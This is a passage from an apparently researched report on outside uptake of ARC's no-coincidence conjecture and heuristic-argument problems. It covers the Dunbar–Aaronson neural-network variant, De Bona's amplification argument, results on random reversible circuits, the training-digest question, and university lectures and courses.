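Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes a₀ zero and lowers the mean square to 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341, but leaves a₁ at 1/2. Each layer therefore multiplies small correlations by 0.25/0.341, or about 0.73. Larger correlations shrink more slowly at first. For example, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43 after one layer, 0.36 after two and 0.29 after three. Once the correlation is small, it falls tenfold every seven or eight layers.

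The constant has to be exact. In his write-up, Aaronson gives it as 1/√π, which would leave the function with a mean of about −0.17. Repeating C with that constant takes correlations to about 0.29, where they stay however deep the network is. He also says that the usual sigmoid has mean zero. This is true of tanh, which is a shifted and stretched logistic sigmoid, but not of the logistic sigmoid itself, which takes only positive values.

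Nearly identical inputs take the most layers to separate. When n is 1,000, two inputs that differ in one entry start with a correlation of 0.998. At first the shifted ReLU multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by about 1.47 per layer, and the correlation takes about 19 layers to fall below one half. Because the gap starts at 2/n and grows geometrically, the number of layers needed grows like log n. This fits the depth Dunbar and Aaronson choose for their version of the conjecture.

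### The conjecture for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 concerns networks with n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n and depth proportional to log n. The weights are random Gaussians and the activation function is tanh. P(C) now means that no input whose entries are all 1 or −1 makes all n outputs negative. The conditions on the verifier are the same as in ARC's conjecture, with networks in place of circuits. They take no position on whether this version is true, but offer it as the correct analogue of ARC's conjecture and hope that others will work on it.

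The numbers as stated, however, are inconsistent. For any one input, each output is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the input is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of hits is exactly 1. If the network behaves like a random function, as the theorem is meant to ensure, the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. A verifier would have to accept the 37% of random networks with no hits while rejecting 99% of all random networks, which is impossible. Some remaining dependence between outputs would not obviously help, since it tends to make hits cluster. With the average fixed at 1, clustering leaves more networks with no hits.

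A simple fix is to use the networks Aaronson describes in his write-up, which have 2n input bits and n outputs. The expected number of hits is then 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is about e^(−2ⁿ), as in ARC's original. This version is probably the best starting point for work on the problem.

Two smaller details also need attention. First, the theorem excludes pairs of inputs that are multiples of each other, but the set of all inputs with entries 1 and −1 contains the negative of each of its members. Since tanh is odd, a network without bias terms gives opposite outputs on such pairs. This does not change the expected number of hits, so it is mostly a matter of wording. Second, ARC's counting argument against lucky circuits needs a finite number of circuits, but Gaussian weights can take infinitely many values. To apply the argument to lucky networks, one would have to round the weights to a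 limited number of digits, which a verifier that reads the weights would need anyway.

The theorem also has limits, most of which Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge. It rests on a perturbative approximation from a 2022 book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which treats a wide network as an infinitely wide one plus corrections that shrink as the width grows. This is standard in physics, but a complexity theorist would want explicit bounds on what the approximation leaves out. The theorem also requires networks to be exponentially wider than they are deep, a condition that a network of width n and depth log n just about meets.

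The most important limit for the conjecture is that the dependence between outputs is only polynomially small. A hit requires n signs to agree at once, so the effect of even a slight correlation compounds across the n signs. If two inputs still have correlation k at the output, the chance that both are hits is roughly e^(2kn/π) times what it would be under independence. With n = 1,000 and k = 0.001, that is nearly double. Hits can therefore be safely treated as independent only if the correlation is well below 1/n, but the corrections the approximation omits are themselves of order 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson say that exponentially small dependence might require exponentially wide networks. Random reversible circuits have the advantage of achieving it at polynomial size.

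The paper's result helps researchers choose which networks to ask about, because it excludes the most familiar activation functions in their usual form. On the scale of uptake, the paper remains a variant. It also benefited from help from people closer to alignment research. According to the acknowledgements, Dmitry Vaintrob, who had helped to extend ARC's triangle-counting result, pointed out the relevant parts of the 2022 book.

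### De Bona's amplification argument

A commenter on the forum copy of ARC's post asked why the conjecture used a figure of 99% instead of covering every success rate below 100%. Neyman replied that 99% was a slightly lazy way to avoid complications. He suspected that a verifier could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. He also suspected that 99% could be replaced with 1 − ε for any small ε, as long as the advice or the running time could grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε.

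De Bona had an idea for proving something of this kind, but it grew too long for a comment. De Bona published it instead as a post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, on 7 March 2025, within about a month of ARC's.

De Bona first asked whether ARC meant 99% of all random circuits or 99% of those that have hits. The difference matters because a correct verifier must accept every circuit without hits. If a fraction α of random circuits have none, the verifier can reject at most 1 − α of all random circuits, so its success rate over all of them cannot come arbitrarily close to 100%. Hilton was content with either reading, and De Bona worked mainly with the one limited to circuits that have hits.

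His argument begins with a verifier V that satisfies the conjecture. A circuit is called a mistake if it has a hit but V accepts it on some advice. Mistakes make up at most 1% of the circuits that have hits. The hit and the advice together prove that a circuit is a mistake, so the set of mistakes is in NP.

Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so any problem in NP can be translated into it. In particular, some polynomial-time procedure f turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has a hit exactly when C is a mistake. De Bona uses f to build a stricter verifier, which accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

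If C has no hits, it is not a mistake, so f(C) has no hits either. V accepts both circuits, and the stricter verifier correctly accepts C. The stricter verifier therefore never rejects a circuit it should accept. If C is a mistake, f(C) has a hit, and the stricter verifier catches the mistake unless V wrongly accepts f(C) too. It remains only to determine how many mistakes the stricter verifier catches.

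Nothing so far guarantees that it catches any. De Bona fills this gap with an assumption he calls Reduction-Regularity. It concerns every NP set L of circuits with hits that contains at most 1% of all such circuits. For each L, he assumes that one can choose the translation f based on L so that at least a fraction δ of the circuits with hits that f produces from random circuits lie outside L. δ may be tiny, but it must be the same positive number for every L.

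When L is the set of mistakes, the assumption implies that the stricter verifier catches at least a fraction δ of them. Repeating the construction with a new translation each time reduces the error rate to at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ after m rounds, so enough rounds make it as small as one likes.

The rounds can greatly increase the running time, because each one runs the previous verifier on a translated circuit, which may be much larger than the original. If every translation takes time proportional to the circuit's size raised to some power γ, then m rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by γᵐ. If δ is 1/2, a generous assumption, and translations take quadratic time, going from an error rate of 1% to one in a million would take 14 rounds and multiply the exponent by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The algorithm would still run in polynomial time, but only in the technical sense. De Bona also notes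 that later translations might take more time than earlier ones, which his estimate does not allow for.

It is less clear whether one should believe Reduction-Regularity. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* itself raises the main objection: V makes mistakes on circuits that look structured, and translating a structured circuit may always produce another structured circuit, on which V would be wrong again. De Bona replies that translating the problem into satisfiability and then back into circuits would probably remove the original structure. He finds the assumption quite reasonable and suggests testing it by experiment.

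This answer seems too optimistic. Translating a formula back into a circuit may erase the old structure, but it introduces a new one. ARC's own translation, for example, leaves a recognisable layout that V could always accept, in which case a detour through satisfiability would catch no errors. A different translation might avoid the problem, but at least some of the time it would have to turn structured circuits into ones that V cannot tell from random circuits. That is a strong requirement, because problems that are hard in the worst case do not usually come with a way to turn their hard instances into typical ones.

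Hilton was also unconvinced, writing that he did not currently see why the assumption should be true, though he might need to think about it more. But a verifier whose running time grows exponentially in 1/ε seemed plausible to him, and an unconditional proof that the conjecture implies one would not have much reduced his confidence in the principle. De Bona thought the stronger statement should make people somewhat less inclined to believe the original, but Hilton, the person best placed to defend the original, was willing to accept both.

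De Bona mentioned a stronger assumption, under which the original verifier V would catch a fixed fraction of the remaining errors in every round. Each round would then add only one more run of V. If the translations did not become slower, the running time would grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε.

Neyman argued, in the thread under *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, that this would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so one can set ε below the probability of any single circuit. An error on even one circuit would then exceed ε, so the verifier could make no errors. At n = 10, ARC's distribution contains about 10⁶⁴¹⁴ circuits, and an ε of around 10⁻⁶⁴¹⁵ would be small enough. The logarithm of 1/ε to base 2 is then only about 21,000, so the verifier would remain practical to run in the theorist's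 sense. Neyman thought it unlikely that anyone could show the equivalence so easily. De Bona replied that the overhead of the translations might still grow with the number of rounds, in which case the equivalence would not follow.

Of the outside work on the conjecture, this exchange comes closest to ordinary theoretical discussion. Someone with no position at ARC proved a conditional statement, ARC's researchers tested it in the thread, and the participants identified which assumption would be too strong. The theorem is a partial result because it is about ARC's own statement rather than a related one. It is a weak partial result because it assumes the conjecture is true and needs another assumption that neither of the two ARC researchers was ready to endorse.

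### Random reversible circuits

The conjecture treats a random reversible circuit like a random permutation. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves part of what this requires.

Given k different inputs, a truly random permutation is equally likely to produce any list of k different outputs. A random circuit is approximately k-wise independent, with error ε, if no statistical test can distinguish its outputs on k different inputs from the random permutation's with an advantage greater than ε. Designers of block ciphers, the scrambling procedures behind much practical encryption, care about this property because it rules out whole classes of attack. Even approximate 2-wise independence protects against the two best known, linear and differential cryptanalysis.

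Gay and colleagues study circuits with a more regular layout than ARC's. The wires lie in a row, and each gate acts on three neighbouring wires, with successive layers offset like bricks in a wall. Their main theorem is that, for N wires, a depth of about N × k², ignoring logarithmic factors, gives approximate k-wise independence with error 2^(−Nk). In a second design, the wires form a square grid, and the circuit alternately scrambles the rows and the columns. Its depth grows only with the square root of N, but it grows with k³ instead of k², and the error is larger, at 2^(−k√N).

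The proof tracks k bit strings at once as random gates act on them. The strings perform a random walk, and the proof bounds how quickly the effect of their starting position fades. Each brickwork layer removes at least roughly a 1/k share of the remaining deviation from the ideal. Because there are 2^(Nk) possible combinations of strings, the walk needs on the order of Nk² layers. Much of the proof adapts methods from quantum physics, where researchers had asked whether their techniques would also work for permutations.

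The dependence on N cannot be improved for these designs. A gate moves information only between neighbouring wires, so in a row of N wires the first and last cannot influence each other until the depth is proportional to N. In a square grid, opposite sides are about √N wires apart.

Gowers, whose essay later inspired ARC's conjecture, introduced random reversible circuits of this general kind in 1996 and proved that polynomially many gates are enough for approximate k-wise independence. Brodsky and Hoory later reduced the number to about N³k² gates on randomly chosen wires. Gay and colleagues show that fewer gates are enough even when the gates are local and their positions are fixed in advance.

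Their theorem also fills a gap in the argument that NP = coNP would make ARC's conjecture true. That argument needs circuits without hits to be rare, which can be proved for brickwork circuits. With N = 3n and k = 2, the outputs for any pair of inputs are within 2^(−6n) of the ideal. Fewer than 2^(4n) ordered pairs of inputs end in n zeros, so the total error over them is below 2^(−2n). The mean and variance of the number of hits are then almost the same as for a random permutation. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no hits is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1% once n reaches about 7, provided the circuit is deep enough. If ARC stated its conjecture for these circuits, a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ without further conditions.

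ARC's suggested distribution is slightly different. It has about n³ gates, the same order as in Brodsky and Hoory's result, but Brodsky and Hoory place gates one at a time instead of in full layers and use a narrower set of gates. A specialist could probably adapt one of the proofs to ARC's distribution, which would be a modest but useful contribution.

None of these theorems shows that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom in the full cryptographic sense, which would cover an attacker who can run the circuit any polynomial number of times. Gay and colleagues cite a 2005 conjecture that 4-wise independence with an exponentially small error is enough for this when the permutation is a composition of reversible gates. They know of no efficient attack against such a circuit. But even a proof would leave ARC's question open, because pseudorandomness limits what one can learn by running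 a circuit on chosen inputs, while ARC's verifier has access to every gate and also receives advice.

The paper arose independently of ARC's problem. It is dated 12 February 2025, the month ARC published the conjecture. Its abstract and stated motivation are about cryptography and do not mention ARC, and the US Army Research Office supported two of its authors. ARC cites the paper in a footnote as prior work on random reversible circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson use it to explain what their networks lack.

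### Other results

Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt's theorems on polygons and permanents are partial results about the settings ARC tried before it turned to circuits. In describing these theorems, ARC does not say whether either man worked there at the time, so they may not count as outside work.

When the Alignment Research Center published the conjecture, it said it had not worked on it directly for a while, which left the problem fairly open to others. Yet nobody in these exchanges proposed a verifier, even for a restricted class of circuits, or proved that some natural kind of verifier must fail. In December 2025, Aaronson named only his paper with Dunbar as progress on the question, and the discussion under De Bona's post contains no later theorem. These sources end before 2026, so a person or an AI system could have proved something more recently.

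## Where have complexity theorists discussed or taught ARC's problems?

Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem is part of Aaronson's wider effort to find alignment problems that theorists can work on. He also accounts for most of the known discussion of ARC's problems in academic settings. His fullest statement is the talk he gave remotely on 29 October 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute's alignment workshop, which he posted on his blog more than a month later. Aaronson is an academic, but the workshop was an alignment event held by a government body. He told the audience that alignment research had made amazing progress in recent years, almost all of it by trying things out, and that he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist could add. Instead, he offered a collection of problems, two from ARC and the rest on topics such as watermarking, backdoors and debate.

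### The conjecture as Aaronson tells it

Aaronson starts from a question about interpretability: what can one learn from a network's weights in polynomial time that one could not learn by running the network? His version of the no-coincidence conjecture concerns networks that read 2n bits and return n real numbers. In one case the weights are independent Gaussians. In the other, every input produces at least one positive output. An input that makes all n outputs negative stands for the catastrophe. Christiano's conjecture then says that networks of the safe kind always have a short certificate, which at least 99% of random networks lack. (Aaronson speaks of proving safety "with (say) 99% confidence", but the 99% is a share of random networks. It is not a degree of belief about any one of them.)

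As with circuits, sampling inputs doesn't help, so any evidence has to come from the weights. This is much of why the problem appeals to Aaronson. He likes that the question has an answer, and he thinks either answer would teach us something about the prospects for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its behaviour.

He mentions that someone might make the stronger conjecture that the problem is in P, meaning that an efficient algorithm could recognise the safe networks without a certificate. Ordinary cryptography gives much more reason to doubt that version than Christiano's, because the random choices used to disguise a safe network can serve as its certificate, and an algorithm that works without a certificate isn't given those choices.

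Aaronson doubts even the weaker conjecture. When a network satisfies the unlikely condition, he suspects that by default it will do so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Deliberate obfuscation leaves a certificate, so his doubt must concern the "inscrutable" networks, which are safe because of some structure that has no short, checkable description. His doubt is an expert's hunch, since he doesn't argue that such networks exist.

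He prefers networks to ARC's reversible circuits because circuits might differ from machine-learning models in ways that matter, though he says he is happy to think about circuits too. He describes them in passing as "say, circuits of Toffoli gates", but the conjecture is trivially true for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. A theorist who knew the problem only from the talk could therefore spend time on a trivial version of it. None of the 50 comments under the post discusses the conjecture.

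### A theory group in Austin

Aaronson also used the talk to recruit. When he announced his grant in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he said that two PhD students and several undergraduates at the University of Texas were already working in this direction. By the time of the write-up, he was looking for more PhD students and for postdocs on two-year fellowships. He wants the group to be a "theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers, who can email him any theoretical computer science question motivated by alignment and may be invited to present it to the group.

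Aaronson thinks theory is worth the trouble because of an argument he heard from Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI, which he joined on leave in 2022. They argued that "we tried it and it worked" is not good enough for safety, because a method that has only worked in practice may fail once the system is much more capable. One reader, Mostafa Touny, worried that theorists were shaping their research to look important beside the successes of practitioners, and asked why proofs would be more useful here than what engineers do. Aaronson answered that theory had been central to enough past progress, above all in cryptography, that it was worth finding out whether it could help here.

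Cryptography is a favourable precedent, though, because cryptographers managed to define security mathematically. Aaronson concedes in the talk that nobody knows how to do this for "this AI will be nice", and asks whether that isn't 90% of the problem. The no-coincidence conjecture avoids this difficulty by replacing bad behaviour with an easily defined property, such as n negative outputs. This gives theorists something to prove, whether or not the replacement keeps what matters.

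Aaronson, who works in Austin, has personal ties to ARC. Christiano is his former student, and Neyman, who did his doctorate in theory at Columbia under Tim Roughgarden, is a friend and collaborator. Aaronson wrote that he and some of his students were working closely with the ARC team, and he has twice shared ARC's advertisement for visiting researchers. His interest is therefore poor evidence that the problems attract theorists who have no connection with the people who posed them.

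### The training digest question

Aaronson got the second ARC problem in the talk from Neyman. Researchers who try to understand a trained model usually work from its weights. They might do better with the full record of its training, including the data and every random choice, but that record is enormous. Neyman asks whether a short summary of it would work just as well.

Aaronson states this as a question in complexity theory, without mentioning learning. A polynomial-time function f turns m bits into n bits, where m is, say, n². The input x represents the training record and f(x) the trained model. f(x) determines some properties of the model that may be hard to compute without x. Is there an efficiently computable digest g(x), O(n) bits long, from which one can efficiently compute the same properties? For n = 1,000, the record would have a million bits, and the digest would have to fit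 into some fixed multiple of a thousand bits.

The problem is hard because one digest must work for a large family of properties, far too many to list in advance. For a single property with a short answer, one can compute the answer while the record is still available and use it as the digest.

Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, let b be a fixed number, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. Repeated squaring computes f(x) quickly, even when x has n² bits. The properties are the values of cˣ mod N for other numbers c. They can be computed from x in the same way, but computing them from bˣ mod N alone is the Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.

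Aaronson's example needs a small repair. He takes b to be a generator of the multiplicative group modulo N, meaning that its powers include every number that shares no factor with N, but no such b exists when N is the product of two different odd primes. Restricting c to powers of b fixes this. If c = bʸ, then cˣ = (bˣ)ʸ, so bˣ determines cˣ even for someone who doesn't know y and can't compute it.

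A short digest does exist. By Euler's theorem, powers modulo N repeat with a period that divides φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), so the remainder of x on division by φ(N) can replace x whatever c is. For example, if N = 5 × 11 = 55, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567, then φ(N) = 4 × 10 = 40 and the digest is 7, the remainder of x on division by 40. The model is 2⁷ = 128, which is 18 modulo 55. For c = 7, which is a power of 2 modulo 55, the property is 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 55.

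The difficulty is computing the digest. Nobody knows how to find φ(N) without factoring N, and anyone who has φ(N) can find the factors with school algebra. The sum p + q equals N − φ(N) + 1, which is 16 in the example, and the two numbers with sum 16 and product 55 are 5 and 11. The digest alone would also be enough to factor N, because subtracting it from x leaves a multiple of φ(N), and a standard method efficiently factors N from any such multiple. So if factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm can compute this digest, even though it exists.

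That rules out one digest, but the question is about all digests. Aaronson says only that it is "totally unclear" how to compute any other short digest that works for every c without factoring N. (He allows it O(m) bits, which must be a slip for O(n), since x itself has m bits.) So this is only a candidate counterexample, and confirming it would require a proof that every suitable digest leads to a factoring algorithm. It would also fail against quantum computers, which can factor efficiently. Even a complete proof would show only that some efficient f has no digest. Real training runs might still have good digests, since training a network is not modular exponentiation.

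In the comments, a reader called Shmi posted GPT-5's suggestion for building counterexamples from one-way functions. Aaronson replied that the main obstacle is finding properties that depend only on f(x), since a typical hard-to-compute bit of x does not. One of the students in Austin had proposed getting around this by taking x from the output of a pseudorandom function, but then x is no longer uniformly random. For uniform x, Aaronson's only example was based on RSA, and he did not have one based even on ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The obvious attempt fails because ordinary Diffie–Hellman works modulo a prime p, so the powers repeat with a period that divides the publicly known p − 1, and anyone can compute the digest.

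Geoffroy Couteau, a cryptographer who had followed the blog for at least ten years without commenting, then offered a construction meant to resist quantum computers. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone picks a random key K and publishes only an encryption of it. Given x, anyone can then compute an encryption of the pair consisting of K and a short hash of K and x together. This encrypted pair is the model f(x). Since a ciphertext determines what it encrypts, every function of the pair is a property of the model. The pair itself would work well as a digest, but reading it would require breaking the encryption.

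Aaronson replied "Cool!!" but raised the concern that somebody had to know K to encrypt it, and then had to keep it secret. He found this hard to make sense of as a picture of machine learning, where one would expect the training record to include how the published encryption came about. His own example doesn't require anyone to keep a secret, because one can pick N at random without anyone knowing its factors.

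The objection can be taken further than he took it. If the record includes K, anybody can compute the pair from it, and the digest exists. If the record leaves K out, having x doesn't help with the properties either, because they depend on K, and Neyman's question concerns only properties that x makes easy. Either way, the construction doesn't seem to be a counterexample, at least as Couteau sketched it. In the RSA example, anyone who has x can easily compute cˣ, and Couteau's version lacks this feature.

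Couteau did not reply under the post, and Neyman did not join in. The exchange was only two comments long, but it is the clearest case in this thread of an academic with no stated connection to ARC attempting one of its problems. He did so in the comments on a blog post, without a paper or prize to prompt him. Aaronson wrote that there was much more to say about the question and left it for another time.

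### Lectures

Since then, Aaronson has included both problems in university talks. The abstract for *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, his talk in Stony Brook University's Della Pietra Lecture Series, lists "Paul Christiano's No-Coincidence Principle" and succinct digests of the training process among the places where theory might help. His blog dates his Stony Brook visit, for two talks, to May 2026. The abstract for his lecture of the same title at the University of Southern California includes the first problem but not the second. Both abstracts credit Christiano by name, as is customary in the field. On the scale of uptake, a lecture of this kind is still only a mention. Its value to ARC would depend on someone in the audience going on to work on the problem, and no paper or post by such a person has come to light.

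He also spoke to the undergraduate mathematics club at the University of Texas in the spring of 2026, and published the talk that May as *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2* (Aaronson, 2026). He began with a question from his eight-year-old son about which powers of 2 can be doubled without carrying a digit. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 32 and 1,024 qualify, and he is almost certain that there are no more, although nobody has any idea how to prove it. Doubling without a carry requires every digit to be 4 or less, and if digits behave randomly, each one has an even chance of that. The chance of another example beyond 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is then roughly 10⁻⁹⁰.

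He told the students that ARC's whole approach depends on making this sort of reasoning precise, and that ARC would readily agree that the results so far are unsatisfying. The lecture is a good introduction for people who have never heard of alignment. As in the other lectures, he was the one who raised ARC's problems.

The blog is itself an important academic venue. According to the same post, he had won the first Luca Trevisan Award for expository work in theoretical computer science, and the award citation describes the blog as "a central meeting place" for conversations across theory and physics. Posting a problem there is as good a way to bring it to complexity theorists' attention as informal publication allows, so the thin response in the comments is more telling than it would be elsewhere.

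### Courses

A course would be better evidence than a lecture, because a lecturer who assigns a problem as reading or homework is treating it as part of the subject. Seven searches on 6 December 2026 found no post or syllabus from a 2026 course by Aaronson on alignment theory, so it is unknown whether he has taught ARC's problems to a class.

Boaz Barak, a theorist who co-wrote a standard textbook on computational complexity and also works at OpenAI, announced a Harvard course on AI safety for autumn 2025 in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Students need to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, so they could follow the statement of the no-coincidence conjecture. In a comment under *learnings from ai safety course so far*, Barak listed seven confirmed guest lecturers from outside OpenAI. Three were from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood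 Research and Apollo Research. None were from ARC, though METR began as ARC's evaluations team. The list suggests that the course leans towards empirical work, but it is only a rough guide to what Barak covers in the other weeks.

In *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, Aaron Roth, a theorist known for work on privacy and fairness, sets out a graduate course for autumn 2026 at the University of Pennsylvania. None of ARC's problems is among its five topics, though this is the course where one would most expect to find them. The topics are the aggregation of human feedback, preference optimization, calibrated prediction, oversight and assistance, and competition between AI systems. The reading list does include a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano as first author, but he wrote it before he founded ARC.

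Roth's choices make sense because Arrow's theorem on voting, Blackwell's approachability theorem and interactive proofs all have decades of results that a lecturer can teach and students can extend in a term project. The literature on the no-coincidence conjecture consists of one blog post, a theorem about activation functions and some forum discussion. A lecturer might leave it out despite finding it interesting, or might never have heard of it.

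Some teaching material also moves from alignment organisations into universities. Iliad, which runs conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment, has released the notes and exercises from a month-long, full-time alignment course in *the iliad intensive course materials*. Like ARC, the course recruits from academic fields, and it is meant for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 contributors helped write the material for the April 2026 cohort. The topics include singular learning theory (a geometric account of how networks learn) and data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples).

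Fields Academy, the teaching arm of a mathematics institute in Toronto, suggests Iliad's alignment curriculum as reading for *Mathematics for AI Safety*, its shared graduate course for 2026–27. It also points students to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. The Iliad material could plausibly introduce ARC's problems to graduate students who don't read alignment forums. The complete list of Iliad's modules would show whether the curriculum covers those problems.

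### Conferences, archives and other blogs

Academics attend Iliad's alignment conferences. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate at the third conference, in August 2026, between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. They mainly discussed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, which is a different line of work from ARC's. The debate was only one session, so it is little evidence of what else was on the programme.

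There is even less evidence from other theorists' blogs. William Gasarch, who writes a long-running complexity blog with Lance Fortnow, commented under the write-up of Aaronson's talk. He made a point about watermarking, that testimonials and award speeches all sound machine-written anyway, and did not mention either of ARC's problems.

By the autumn of 2026, the news in complexity theory was about AI systems proving theorems. In October, the day after OpenAI released its results on 372 problems, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed twelve entries that he expected to follow most closely. They included the Unique Games Conjecture and a problem that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, but none of ARC's problems. He called the list a small sampling, so the release could still have contained results on ARC's problems, but the list shows how much else was competing for a complexity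 theorist's attention that month.

No mention of ARC's problems has turned up in ECCC, in the accepted papers of STOC, FOCS, CCC and ITCS for 2025 and 2026, or in the programmes of the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, but there is no record of a search either. The same is true of the blogs of Fortnow and Gasarch, Gil Kalai and Barak, apart from the comment and the course announcement already mentioned. Without a search, we can't conclude that the problems went unmentioned in any of these places. Searching for "no-coincidence" or for citations of Dunbar and Aaronson would be a sensible start, since a theorist who used the problem only as motivation might mention it in a single line of an introduction.

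## Who took up the 2022 problem of formalising heuristic arguments?

ARC posed a looser problem more than two years before it published the no-coincidence conjecture. In November 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether an algorithm could weigh plausible but unproved arguments by exact rules. The two substantial pieces of work that followed are a chapter of Neyman's doctoral thesis and a joint paper by ARC's researchers and one academic. People who posed the problem wrote or co-wrote both, so neither counts as uptake, and others have produced very little.

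### The presumption of independence

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Nobody had proved it when ARC wrote, but a short calculation makes it plausible. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, which grows without limit as N increases.

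Christiano and colleagues call the multiplication step the presumption of independence. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we assume by default that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. A later argument can overturn this assumption. For example, the same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but this prediction fails because one number in each pair is even. For twin primes, the known corrections are smaller and raise the estimate by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is.

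Christiano and colleagues do not present the idea as new. Terence Tao stated it in a 2012 blog post, where he used it to justify the abc conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Tao's "basic heuristic" treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be correlated. His "advanced" version treats events with a known correlation as independent once that correlation has been allowed for. Christiano and colleagues would keep both rules, but want a version precise enough for an algorithm to apply.

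### Fermat's last theorem, estimated

One of their examples is Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but one can ask how likely a solution would seem to someone who didn't have the proof.

When n = 4 and b is no larger than a, a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. For a = 6, this interval contains 1,296 numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If the two properties are unrelated, the chance that some number has both is about 6/1,296, or 0.5%. Smaller values of a contribute nothing, because their intervals contain no fourth power. Adding the shrinking contributions of larger values gives a total of 2.8%. Further arguments then successively revise this figure.

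| Argument | Estimated chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| A direct check finds no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the interval | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The direct check works because 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴. (The paper gives the range as 4⁴ to 5⁴, an error that doesn't affect the result.) All these arguments are sound, yet the last two move the estimate away from the true answer, which is zero. This is why ARC does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate.

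For n = 3, the same method is badly wrong at first. It predicts that solutions almost certainly exist, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which is mildly surprising because the estimated chance of that was about 5%. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution arises this way from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

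But the method also gives a better prediction than Euler's for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988.

### What an estimator takes in and returns

A heuristic estimator would read a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a number even when no argument settles the question. Like a verifier, it does not have to find the arguments itself. It needs to accept a whole set of them because any single argument might be overturned by another. Christiano and colleagues list six conditions:

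- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it (respect for proofs).
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Adding an irrelevant argument changes nothing.
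- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The last two are the informal ones, since "irrelevant" and "related" have no definition here.

One simple candidate estimator returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds, but it isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimate for AB is then 1/2, although 1/4 would be sensible. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. These four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

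The main open question is whether some estimator accepts the arguments that mathematicians find valid without accepting spurious ones. Each test case would consist of a quantity, an informal argument about it and the value the argument supports. Given a formal version of the argument, the estimator should return roughly that value, even if an adversary also supplies any number of misleading arguments. Because someone could cheat by building the answers into the algorithm, ARC planned to keep a private set of test cases. It expected to find plenty, guessing from a sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory that it could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures.

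They suggest starting with circuits and estimating the share of inputs that produce a 1. In their three-input example, presuming independence at every gate gives 30/64, while the true share is 2/8. The following circuit has the same figures. Let A be "(x or y) and exactly one of x and z", let B be "(y or z) and exactly one of x and z", and let the output be 1 when exactly one of A and B is true. Presuming independence gives A and B a chance of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 each, which is correct. It then gives a 9/64 chance that both are true, but the actual chance is 1/4 because A and B share the condition on x and z. An argument that pointed this out should lower the estimate for the output to 1/4.

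ARC's best candidate in 2022 kept track of whichever correlations the arguments pointed out. It often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Neyman's thesis

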